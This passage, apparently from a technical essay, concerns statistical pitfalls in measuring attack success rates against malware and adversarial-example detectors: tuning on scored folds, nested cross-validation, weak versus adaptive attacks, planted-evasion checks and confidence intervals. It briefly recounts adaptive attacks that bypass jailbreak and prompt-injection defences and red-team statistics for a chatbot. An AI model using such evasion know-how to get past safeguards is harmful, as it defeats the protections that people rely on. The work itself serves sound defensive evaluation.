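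*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured such agreement among 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. For equally accurate models, that much agreement would reduce the inflation by a little over a third. Attack settings that differ only in step size might agree even more, while attacks that alter different parts of a file might agree less.

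The inflation can be larger when the evaluator looks at each result before choosing the next setting. Mania and colleagues give an error bound that grows with $\sqrt{\log K / n}$ for $K$ settings fixed in advance and scored on $n$ samples. If each choice depends on earlier scores, the error can grow with $\sqrt{K/n}$ in the worst case. Going from 20 to 400 settings multiplies the first quantity by about 1.4 and the second by about 4.5, though Mania and colleagues find that the worst case doesn't arise in practice.

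People developing an attack normally choose between versions of it using the same measure they report. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had a language model propose ten additions to an attack generator's prompt and kept the one with the highest mean success rate. If they scored each candidate on 384 attacks, the number they used to study the original generator, choosing among ten equally good candidates would inflate the winner's measured success rate by at most about four percentage points.

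An inflated rate can mislead anyone comparing attacks, though an operator might consider it harmless because it errs on the side of caution. A new attack with 100 settings can appear to beat an older one with a single setting even if the two are equally good. An inflated rate can also make a useful defence look like a failure.

### Tuning the detector on the scored folds

The same arithmetic applies when the evaluator chooses the detector with the lowest attack success rate, but the error then favours the detector. If 20 detector designs each have a true rate of 30%, and each is tested on its own 100 attacked samples, the lowest observed rate will be about 30 − 8.6 = 21.4%. A paper that reported this rate for the chosen design would understate its true rate by almost nine points.

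Cross-validated error rates have the same problem. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples each, with 6,000 random features and two classes that didn't differ. No classifier can have a true error below 50% on such data. For each dataset they tried a range of settings and recorded the lowest cross-validated error, which averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

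They also cite studies in which researchers chose the features using the whole dataset, cross-validated only the later steps, and got error estimates close to zero even when the classes didn't differ. Choosing the measurements outside the folds, as may have happened in *EVAX*, carries the same risk, although the size of the effect depends on the number of candidate measurements and the number of samples.

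On more typical data the bias is smaller. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier with two settings on 13 benchmark datasets. They compared choosing the settings once, using all the data, with choosing them again within each of ten folds. Choosing once gave a lower estimated error on every dataset, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. On a thyroid dataset, the estimate was 3.74% instead of 4.28%, which makes the classifier appear to make about an eighth fewer mistakes.

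Tuning can also lead to a worse choice. Cawley and Talbot tried a more flexible version of their classifier, with a separate setting for every feature. On a heart-disease dataset, this version scored better on the measure used for tuning, but its error on new samples was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version. An attacker who tunes many settings on a few samples can likewise end up with a weaker attack.

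#### The threshold

A threshold set on the scoring fold makes false alarms look rarer than they are. Suppose the fold has 200 benign samples and the evaluator sets the threshold as low as possible while flagging only two of them, for a reported false positive rate of 1%. The threshold is then just above the third-highest benign score. A new benign sample is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 3 in 201 chance, or 1.5%, of ranking in the top three and being flagged. A true rate of 1% would require a higher threshold, which would let more attacks succeed. With 10,000 benign samples, the expected rate would be 1.01%, so the error would be negligible.

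If the evaluator instead sets the threshold on other benign samples, the results on the scoring fold will show the higher false positive rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* warns that an operator may also be unable to reproduce a threshold chosen on test data, because real network traffic is so varied.

#### The length of training

Adversarial training, a common defence, trains a model on altered samples. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that too much of it makes a model less robust. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, their model misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images at its best point during training, but 51.4% by the end. TRADES, another defence, had a published error of 43.4%, but its developers had used the test set to choose the best version. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error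 rose to 50.6%.

Nearly all of these gaps of seven or eight points reflect a real benefit of stopping early rather than selection bias. In another run with a smaller model, Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using 1,000 separate validation images. The error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they chose the best version on the test set itself, so the selection effect was only 0.2 points. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and versions from the same training run tend to make similar mistakes, so chance had little influence on which version came out best. With 100 attacked samples, chance could matter much more.

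The stopping point had a larger effect on the comparison between defences. When Rice and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint from ordinary adversarial training, its error under the same attack was 42.3%, slightly lower than the published result for TRADES. The apparent advantage of TRADES came from stopping its training at the right time.

#### How common the problem is

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found "data snooping" at least partly present in 73% of them. Two reviewers assessed each paper and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. The term covers tuning a model by k-fold cross-validation on the final test data and reporting those results, but also training on samples from the future and removing samples based on information that wouldn't be available in practice. The share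 of papers that tuned on their scored samples could therefore be much lower than 73%. The reviewers often couldn't tell whether the choice of settings was biased, because the papers didn't describe how the settings were chosen.

### When reuse does little harm

Years of tuning on the same test data do not always make a benchmark useless for comparing models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the best-known machine-learning benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the more accurate models generally lost less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

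Tuning on the old test sets would probably have produced the opposite pattern, because the newest models come after the most years of tuning. Recht and colleagues instead attribute the drop to slightly harder images in the new test sets.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could repeatedly see their scores on one part of the test data, while another part, hidden until the end, decided the winner. The two scores usually agreed closely. Even among the top submissions, any overfitting was typically less than one percentage point. Most exceptions had very small test sets or parts that weren't random samples of the same data. One competition had only 90 samples in the visible part, and another drew all its data from seven people.

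These findings fit the arithmetic above. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most entries had about 35,000 submissions and 249,344 visible test samples. Even if the submissions had been independent and equally good, choosing the best would have inflated its score by only about 0.4 points. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test samples as protection against overfitting. Many detector evaluations have only a few hundred attacked samples, so they can't rely on that protection.

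The number of choices also matters. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, points out that selection bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. An evaluator who tries three similar attack settings on 5,000 files need not worry much about this bias. Misleading folds are then a bigger concern, and Roelofs and colleagues likewise suspect that differences between datasets are a bigger problem than repeated use of test data.

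Training an attack on the scored samples is still unsafe. Kaggle contestants saw only an overall score for each submission, but a trained attack learns from individual samples. This is how Hu and Tan's retrained surrogate could do very well on its training samples and very badly on new ones.

### Nested cross-validation

Avoiding tuning altogether isn't a good solution, since an untuned attack may be too weak to find evasions that exist. Nested cross-validation allows tuning but keeps it away from the scored samples. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, it is the same procedure that the statistician Stone had earlier called "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". An inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop measures the result:

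```
divide the groups of related samples into k outer folds
for j = 1 to k:
    T ← all samples outside outer fold j
    divide the groups in T into m inner folds
    for each detector setting d:
        for i = 1 to m:
            train a detector with d on T without inner fold i
            set its threshold without using inner fold i
            for each attack setting a:
                s(d, a, i) ← success rate of a on inner fold i
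        for each attack setting a:
            S(d, a) ← average of s(d, a, 1), ..., s(d, a, m)
    d* ← the detector setting whose highest S(d, a) is lowest
    a* ← the attack setting with the highest S(d*, a)
    train f_j with d* on T and set its threshold using T
    r_j ← success rate of a* against f_j on outer fold j
report the average of r_1, ..., r_k
```

The procedure finds the most successful attack on each detector setting, then keeps the setting whose most successful attack has the lowest success rate. A trained attack must also learn only from the samples in T, excluding the inner fold during tuning. The success rate used to choose a detector should count every malicious sample missed after the attack, so that the procedure doesn't favour a poor detector.

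The rates from the inner loop are biased because the procedure picks the highest and lowest of them. This doesn't bias the reported result as long as the evaluator reports only the outer rates. If the evaluator tuned both the detector and the attack on the scored folds, the two biases would partly cancel. With four detector settings, 20 attack settings, and 100 independent samples and a true rate of 30% for every combination, the reported rate would be about 36%. The error would change with the number of settings, so the evaluator can't count on the biases cancelling.

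Varma and Simon found that nested cross-validation removed most of the bias in their simulation. On data with no class differences, it gave an average error of 54.2%, close to the true 50%. They attribute the remaining gap to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but an extra sample can't improve accuracy when the classes don't differ. A more likely cause is that removing one sample from two classes of 20 leaves 19 training samples in that sample's class and 20 in the other, which can bias the classifier towards the larger class.

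#### The cost

Suppose there are 1,000 malicious samples, four detector settings and 20 attack settings. An attack run uses one attack setting against one detector on one set of malicious samples, and includes any training the attack needs. A search still covers one sample.

| Procedure | Detector trainings | Attack runs | Searches by a per-sample attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning and scoring on the same five folds | 20 | 400 | 80,000 |
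| Nested, five outer and five inner folds | 105 | 2,005 | 321,000 |
| One validation set and one test set, 200 malicious samples each | 5 | 81 | 16,200 |

With $B$ detector settings and $A$ attack settings, the nested procedure requires $k(mB + 1)$ detector trainings and $k(mAB + 1)$ attack runs. A per-sample attack on $n$ malicious samples requires $n[(k-1)AB + 1]$ searches. The extra computation comes from repeating the tuning for every outer fold.

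Cawley and Talbot argued in 2010 that computers had become fast enough that there was little excuse for biased shortcuts. Their argument is more convincing for a small classifier than for an attack in which a large language model rewrites every sample several times. An evaluator can save computation by using only some of the malicious samples in the inner loop, where the rates just have to be accurate enough to choose between settings. With enough data, using a single validation set and a single test set takes much less computation still.

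Tuning the attack against just one detector would also save work, but it would favour the other detectors. Hu and Tan retrained a random forest on MalGAN's altered samples, and it then detected all of them, including those made from test malware. A defender who stopped there, without retuning the attack, would have reported a perfect defence. When Hu and Tan retrained MalGAN against the new forest, detection fell back to zero, and the same happened in all ten rounds of the experiment.

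#### What the result describes

The settings may differ between outer folds, so the average measures the whole tuning procedure rather than a single detector. To build the detector for use, the designer runs the inner loop once more on all the data. If the settings vary greatly across the outer folds but the success rates are similar, the choice of settings probably matters little. If the success rates also vary widely, the tuning may be unreliable.

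The outer folds protect the result only if the evaluator makes no further choices based on them. An evaluator might run the nested procedure for three separate defences and publish only the lowest rate. If all three have a true attack success rate of 30% and each is tested on 1,000 independent attacked samples, the published rate will be about 1.2 percentage points too low on average. Publishing all three results avoids this.

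## When a low rate reflects a weak attack

Nested cross-validation can give an accurate success rate for an attack that misses most of the ways past a detector. If the attack stops searching too early or ignores part of the defence, its rate will be low in every fold, whether or not the detector is robust. Dividing the data more carefully doesn't help, because the fault is in the attack.

### A lower bound on the best attack

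For a malicious sample $x$, let $s^*(x)$ be 1 if at least one permitted alteration would count as a success, and 0 if none would. Let $s_A(x)$ be 1 if attack $A$ actually finds one. An attack can't find an alteration that doesn't exist, so $s_A(x)$ is never larger than $s^*(x)$. Averaging over samples gives

$$\text{ASR}_A = \mathbb{E}[s_A(x)] \le \mathbb{E}[s^*(x)] = \text{ASR}^*$$

where $\text{ASR}^*$ is the success rate of the best possible attack within the same limits.

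Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make this argument for a model's average loss. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of the error on new data, but error measured with one particular attack is a downward-biased estimate of the worst-case error. They call the gap the model's "obscurity" to that attack. For one image defence, accuracy on attacked images fell from 75% in the original evaluation to zero under a stronger attack.

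The bound holds only if the attack respects its limits. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct the first version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because a bug had let the attack change images by ten times the permitted amount. The attack ran in stages, and the code measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. In the corrected version, the attack saves its altered images and a separate program checks them against the original defence. Malware evaluators can do the same with altered files.

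Testing more samples doesn't correct for a weak attack. With 100 attacked samples, a measured success rate of 12% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 18%. With 10,000, the interval narrows to between 11.4% and 12.6%. If the best attack would succeed 60% of the time, both intervals greatly underestimate the detector's vulnerability. More folds don't help either, because each one repeats the same inadequate search, so similar rates across ten folds may only show that the attack fails consistently.

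*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trained a second model to check an image classifier's predictions. Of the CIFAR-10 images that fooled the classifier, about 57% also got past the second model under each of three attacks that shared the same limit on changes to the image, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points across three training runs. Under a fourth attack, with a different kind of limit, 96% got past it. On images this small, the fourth attack's limit permits every change that the first limit does and many more, so 57% may still be close to the highest rate possible under the first limit. But the small spread between runs gave no indication that a different kind of attack would reach 96%.

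### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack, such as a published list of prompts or a pool of files altered years earlier, is prepared without regard to the detector under test. An adaptive attack is designed around that detector, and the attacker keeps revising it when it fails. Running a new search against each fold detector doesn't make an attack adaptive, because a standard program with default settings may do that and still be badly suited to the defence.

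Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, reexamined PAD-SMA, an Android malware detector paired with a second model that looks for adversarial samples. In an earlier evaluation, 15 attacks with no limit on the number of changes had each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time. The paper's own attack, also without a limit, succeeded 94.56% of the time. With fewer than ten changed features, it succeeded 36.34% of the time, more than twice the earlier upper bound.

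Much of that increase was possible without the new attack. Two older methods reached about 80% against PAD-SMA after the researchers tuned them to each defence, ran them longer and improved how they handled yes-or-no features. The 16.55% rate was therefore a poor measure of the detector's robustness. The experiments altered lists of features, not working apps, so the higher rates don't show how much functioning malware would get through.

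Knowing about one component of a detector can be enough to change the result. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a detector with three stages: signatures (known byte patterns), a model that examines the file, and a model that examines how the file behaves when run. In the most robust version, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker ignored them, but only about 25% when the attacker avoided material that triggers them.

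Ponte and colleagues counted a file as evading detection if any of several attacks worked on it. This raises the measured rate but can't push it above $\text{ASR}^*$ for those files, because every successful attack still uses a permitted alteration. They describe their results as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve because they didn't optimise any attack against the whole system, which would have meant waiting for the slow behavioural stage at every step.

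The pattern extends to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, as *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) recounts.

### Planting an evasion for the attack to find

When an attack fails, either no evasion exists or the attack missed it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a test that removes the first possibility. They modify the defended model so that every sample has at least one adversarial version, then run the original attack on the modified model. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

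1. Generate many slightly altered copies of the image, usually 999, and one copy altered by the full permitted amount.
2. Keep all of the model's layers except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the fully altered copy from the others.
3. Check that the separation is perfect. The fully altered copy is now a guaranteed adversarial sample.
4. Run the original attack from the unaltered image and record whether it finds this copy or any other that the new layer puts in the same class.

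The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs 95% to pass. Zimmermann and colleagues also try a few hundred random alterations per image. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to measure the attack's strength.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test, which used 512 CIFAR-10 images. Other researchers had already broken 11 of the 13 defences, so this result doesn't show that 85% of all published evaluations are inadequate. The two unbroken defences are more informative, because the test predicted a weakness in them that nobody had yet demonstrated.

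Against one defence, the attack found the planted sample only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let part of the model change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and allowed more steps, the rate rose to 100%, and robust accuracy, the share of attacked images classified correctly, fell from 60% to at most 1%. The other defence, ML-LOO, includes a detector of adversarial images, which the original attack ignored. An attack that accounted for the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to less than 12%.

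Defences that use a detector, such as ML-LOO, need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted sample must also get past the detector. But the detector might rarely flag anything in this artificial task, so an attack that doesn't account for the detector could still pass. The inverted version requires the attack to find a planted sample that the detector flags. An attack that properly accounts for the detector should pass both versions.

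Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so passing doesn't prove that an evaluation is good. One passed because its attack worked, but the evaluators had given the attack the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones. As a result, on images that the model had misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. Four of the improved attacks broke their defences but failed the test by scoring below 95%, so an attack that fails can still be useful. Their scores suggest that even stronger attacks exist.

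### Running the check inside each fold

Zimmermann and colleagues didn't use cross-validation, but an evaluator could add a similar check to each round:

```
for j = 1 to k:
    train f_j on every fold except j and set its threshold
    for each x in a random subset of the malicious samples in fold j:
        choose a permitted alteration x' of x
        h ← copy of f_j, refitted to flag x and slight alterations of it
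            but to miss x'
        a(x) ← 1 if the attack gets x past h, otherwise 0
        b(x) ← 1 if random search with as many tries does, otherwise 0
    c_j ← average of a(x)
    d_j ← average of b(x)
    r_j ← success rate of the attack against f_j on fold j
report r_j, c_j and d_j for every fold
```

Here $r_j$ is the usual success rate, $c_j$ is the attack's test score and $d_j$ is the score of random guessing. A low $r_j$ is evidence of robustness only if $c_j$ is close to 1 and well above $d_j$.

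Each fold needs its own check because an attack may work properly on one detector and get stuck on another. *More Is Never Less* (2026) similarly repeats its attacks on a malware detector every month because each retraining may change the detector's robustness. Checking 50 samples in each of five folds adds 250 searches by the attack, plus the refitting and the random search.

For malware, the planted sample $x'$ must be a file that the attacker could build, such as the source file with permitted additions. Refitting a neural network is straightforward because only the last layer changes. A random forest has no such layer, so the evaluator would need another way to plant the sample.

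If the attack fails the check, the evaluator should improve it using the inner folds of the nested procedure and then rerun every outer fold. Dropping only the folds with low scores would bias the average towards detectors that the attack happens to work well against.

Dividing the success rate by the test score does not correct for a weak attack. The original attack on the defence that Zhang and colleagues studied found 60% of the planted samples, and the model misclassified 38% of CIFAR-10 test images under that attack. Dividing 38% by 0.6 gives 63%, but the model misclassified 89% under stronger attacks. Planted samples can be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so a low score shows that an attack is weak but not how weak it is.

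A newer method plants samples in the training data for a different purpose. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training images, choosing ones that a model would easily confuse. They then tested whether small changes to these images could make the trained model return to the correct label. This worked for 91.1% of the images for which the model had learned the wrong label, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 36.8%. The comparison shows how much weaker a model can be on its most vulnerable samples than on average, but it doesn't test whether the attack missed evasions that exist.

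### Misconceptions about hardened malware detectors

Adversarial training makes weak attacks especially misleading, because the detector may learn to resist only the attack used in training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) trained over 1,000 Android malware detectors using Rubik, a framework for varying the data, features, detector and training attack. One neural network trained on samples from the PK-Greedy attack had a robust accuracy of 63.6% against that attack but only 0.3% against another, EvadeDroid.

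Bostani and colleagues identify four misconceptions in how researchers evaluate such detectors.

**Robust accuracy is enough.** Some detectors resist an attack fairly well before any adversarial training, so a high final figure may owe little to the training. Bostani and colleagues recommend reporting the share of the possible improvement that was achieved:

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v} \times 100$$

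where $R_v$ and $R_h$ are the robust accuracies, in percent, before and after hardening. If two detectors both end at 70%, one from 60% and the other from 20%, the relative gains are 25% and 62.5%. This is the right comparison for judging the training method. Someone choosing between the two finished detectors should still treat them as equal against that attack.

**An attack that uses full knowledge of the detector isn't necessarily the strongest.** PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the detector and EvadeDroid uses none, yet EvadeDroid was more successful against most of the neural networks hardened with one common method. The two attacks change apps in different ways. A fully informed attacker could also run EvadeDroid, so the strongest fully informed attack is at least as successful if it may make the same changes.

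Repeating an experiment makes its result more reliable, but neither repetition nor fixing the random seeds makes the attack stronger. Bostani and colleagues found that the same model could score differently from run to run, and that repeating every run is impractical in large studies. They recommend fixing the seeds, which makes a result reproducible but hides how much it depends on the seed.

Assuming that modified malware is realistic whenever it still works can make the success rate too high, because a defender may be able to filter out the attacker's changes before the detector examines the file. This error is the opposite of using a weak attack, which makes the rate too low.

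### When the attackers are limited

Many defenders will never face the best possible attacker. Eykholt, Ahmed and Vaishnavi (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers assume attackers can do too much, which produces attacks that poorly reflect the real world and requires defences to be almost perfect. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says security should aim to raise the attacker's costs as much as possible at the least cost to the defender. A detector can meet that aim even if a determined expert always evades it.

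Much of this objection is about the attacker's limits, which the evaluator can set in the test. If real attackers get ten queries and have no copy of the detector, the evaluator can impose those limits and search as hard as possible for attacks within them. The resulting bound is relevant to a defender who faces those attackers. Limited skill or patience is harder to build into a test and less safe to rely on, since one expert can share a working tool with thousands of others.

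A fixed-attack rate measures how well a detector handles existing attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) deliberately tests detectors on published jailbreak prompts to find out whether they cover known families consistently before attackers adapt. The same fixed set can also show whether an update has reintroduced an old weakness. A high rate is a problem even without adaptive attacks, because anyone can use the published ones. A low rate doesn't show how the detector will perform once attackers adapt to it.

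An adaptive rate is better for deciding whether to rely on a detector against people who will study it. It is still a lower bound that depends on the effort behind the attack. If a team spends a month attacking one detector and a day attacking another, the second may look more robust for that reason alone.

### Two errors in one number

A reported rate can be too high for the attack that the evaluator chose and too low for the best attacker. Imagine 20 settings of a weak attack, each with a true success rate of 12% and each tested on its own 100 samples. By the earlier formula for selection bias, the highest observed rate will be about 18%. If the best attack within the same limits would succeed 60% of the time, the total error is

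$$\underbrace{(18 - 12)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{(12 - 60)}_{\text{weak attack}} = -42 \text{ percentage points}$$

Removing the selection error would lower the reported rate from 18% to 12%, which is correct for the attack but even further from 60%. The 18% figure still isn't a better estimate, because the selection error is unrelated to the evasions the attack missed. The evaluator would have reported 18% even if 12% had been the best possible rate.

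A weak attack can also lead the evaluator to choose the wrong detector. Suppose the best attack succeeds 40% of the time against detector A and 80% against detector B, but the evaluator's attack succeeds 30% of the time against A and 10% against B. An evaluator using nested cross-validation would probably choose B and report a rate of about 10%, with no selection bias to correct.

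## How uncertain the rate is

Suppose an evaluator attacks 500 malicious samples and 60 of the attacks succeed, a rate of 12%. A second batch of 500 would probably give a slightly different rate, and so would detectors trained on different data. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, using a method that captures that rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The true rate is what the same attack would achieve, under the same counting rule, on an unlimited supply of similar samples, not the success rate of the best possible attack. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that intervals and significance tests account for chance variation, not for systematic errors such as a lenient judge.

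### Five hundred separate samples

In the simplest case, the evaluator trains one detector and attacks 500 samples that have nothing to do with one another. If the true rate is $p$, the observed rate $\hat{p}$ varies around it with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $n$ is 500. In about 95% of experiments the two differ by less than $z = 1.96$ standard errors. The Wilson interval consists of every value of $p$ for which this holds:

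$$(\hat{p} - p)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Solving the quadratic for $p$ gives the two ends:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.1238 \pm 0.0287}{1.0077}$$

The interval runs from 9.4% to 15.1%. A simpler formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives almost the same result here, 12% plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. It fails when no attack succeeds, because the margin is then zero.

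### Several variants of each source

Suppose the 500 adversarial samples are five variants of each of 100 source samples. Keeping the variants of a source in one fold prevents leakage, but it doesn't make their results independent. If one variant gets past the detector, the others probably will too, so each extra variant adds less information than a new source would.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two variants of the same source, and $m$ the number of variants per source. The variance of the success rate is then larger than for independent samples by a factor called the design effect:

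$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With five variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 500 samples are worth about as much as 500/3 ≈ 167 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.8 to 4.9 points. At a success rate of 12%, this correlation means that if one variant succeeds, any other variant of the same source succeeds 56% of the time. Other correlations give:

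| Correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 357 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 167 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 6.4 |

Making more variants of each source soon stops reducing the uncertainty much. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample from 100 sources cannot exceed 200, even with thousands of variants of each.

The evaluator can get the standard error by calculating a success rate for each source, taking the standard deviation of those 100 rates and dividing it by $\sqrt{100}$. This doesn't require a separate estimate of the correlation, because the sources are independent even though variants of the same source aren't.

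In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) warns against using the effective sample size in an exact binomial interval, which is defined only for a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a model that includes the correlation, such as one that draws each source's success probability from a beta distribution.

Kaur's example of the problem is the model card for Claude 2, an older chatbot from Anthropic. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts, and for four of them the chatbot gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what a user would experience. For one of the four prompts, about half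 of the responses were judged more harmful than a refusal, so responses to the same prompt didn't always succeed or fail together. Across nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, and none that described how the trials depended on one another.

### Why the spread of the fold rates is misleading

Cross-validation makes results depend on one another even when every sample has its own source. Suppose the 500 samples are split into five folds of 100, with 8, 15, 10, 16 and 11 successes. The standard deviation of the five fold rates is 3.4 points. Dividing it by $\sqrt{5}$ gives a standard error of 1.5 points and a margin of 3.0 points. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of evaluation mistakes across 2,047 datasets, describes this calculation as the default in practice.

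The division by $\sqrt{k}$ is valid only if the fold rates are independent. With five folds, any two detectors share three quarters of their training data, and with ten folds they share eight ninths. In the five-fold case, each sample is used to train four detectors, so an unusual sample that makes a detector easy to evade can raise the success rate in four folds at once.

Three quantities determine the variance of a cross-validated rate. Let $a_1$ be the variance of a single result, $a_2$ the covariance of two results in the same fold, and $a_3$ the covariance of two results in different folds. For $n$ samples in equal folds of $b$ samples each, the formula that Bates and colleagues give comes to

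$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{a_1 + (b-1)\,a_2 + (n-b)\,a_3}{n}$$

If $a_2$ and $a_3$ are zero, only the ordinary binomial variance remains, but both are typically positive. The spread of the fold rates reflects $a_1$ and $a_2$ but not $a_3$, because a positive $a_3$ moves all the fold rates up or down together. The squared standard error calculated from the spread is therefore too small by exactly $a_3$ on average. If the fold rates have a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error for five folds is 1.5 times the calculated one.

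We can't estimate $a_3$ from one run of cross-validation. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data. If all five fold rates are high, the true rate may be high or the dataset may have raised them all together, and we can't tell which from a single dataset. The theorem doesn't rule out approximations or methods that use more than one run.

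#### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

The best-known approximation comes from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. For $J$ results with a standard deviation of $s$, it replaces the usual standard error, $s/\sqrt{J}$, with

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

where $n_{\text{test}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of test and training samples in each round. The second term stands in for the unknown covariance. It amounts to assuming that the correlation between two results equals the share of the data used for testing, which is 0.2 with five folds.

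In the example, the corrected standard error is $3.4 \times \sqrt{1/5 + 1/4} = 2.3$ points. The estimate of $s$ is also rough because it comes from only five folds, so the multiplier should come from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives 2.78 instead of 1.96. The margin is then 6.3 points, and the interval is 5.7% to 18.3%. Without the correction to the standard error, the margin would be 4.2 points.

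Nadeau and Bengio designed the correction for repeated random splits, where it matters even more. With 100 random 80:20 splits of the same data, the uncorrected standard error is $s/10$, and more splits would shrink it toward zero. The corrected standard error is $0.51s$, and it stays above $0.5s$ however many splits the evaluator runs, because repeated splits add no new samples.

#### How often the intervals miss

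Bates and colleagues measured the problem in simulations where they knew the true error. In each simulation, they generated 90 samples with 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, and fitted a classifier with ten-fold cross-validation. The standard interval treats the 90 results as independent, as the simple binomial formula above does. It should have missed the true error in 10% of the simulations but missed it in 31%. The variance estimate needed to be 2.65 times as large, which would make the interval about 1.6 times as wide.

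The shortfall was smaller in easier settings. With 100 samples and 20 features, the intervals missed 14% or 18% of the time, depending on how separable the classes were. For ordinary linear regression with 20 features, coverage was poor with fewer than about 400 samples. So a margin of 2.8 points could be nearly right for a simple detector trained on thousands of files but much too small for a flexible one trained on a hundred.

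Bates and colleagues also offer a remedy. They call it nested cross-validation, but its purpose is to measure uncertainty, not to choose settings:

```
repeat many times:
    divide the data into k folds
    for j = 1 to k:
        c ← cross-validated rate on the other k - 1 folds
        train a detector on those k - 1 folds
        h ← its rate on fold j
        record A = (c - h)^2
        record B = the squared standard error of h
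report (average of A) - (average of B)
```

The squared difference A includes both the error of the cross-validated rate and the chance error of the rate on fold j. Subtracting B removes the chance error, leaving an estimate of the mean squared error of the cross-validated rate. In two of the simulated settings with 90 samples, this reduced the share of intervals that missed from 28% and 30% to 13%.

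The amount of computation is a serious obstacle when the evaluation includes an attack. With ten folds and the 200 repetitions that Bates and colleagues used, the procedure trains 20,000 detectors. With 500 malicious samples and a fresh attack on each detector, it also runs a million searches, compared with 500 for ordinary cross-validation.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* tested intervals that need less computation on real data, using the AUROC of ordinary classifiers without an attacker. The researchers held out half of each dataset, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether a nominal 95% interval contained the AUROC on the held-out half. The default interval contained it only 55% of the time, across three types of classifier and about 1,800 datasets. Using the t distribution raised this to 70%. In a second experiment with three repetitions, the Nadeau–Bengio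 correction reached about 76%, and leaving out the division by $\sqrt{k}$ reached about 87%.

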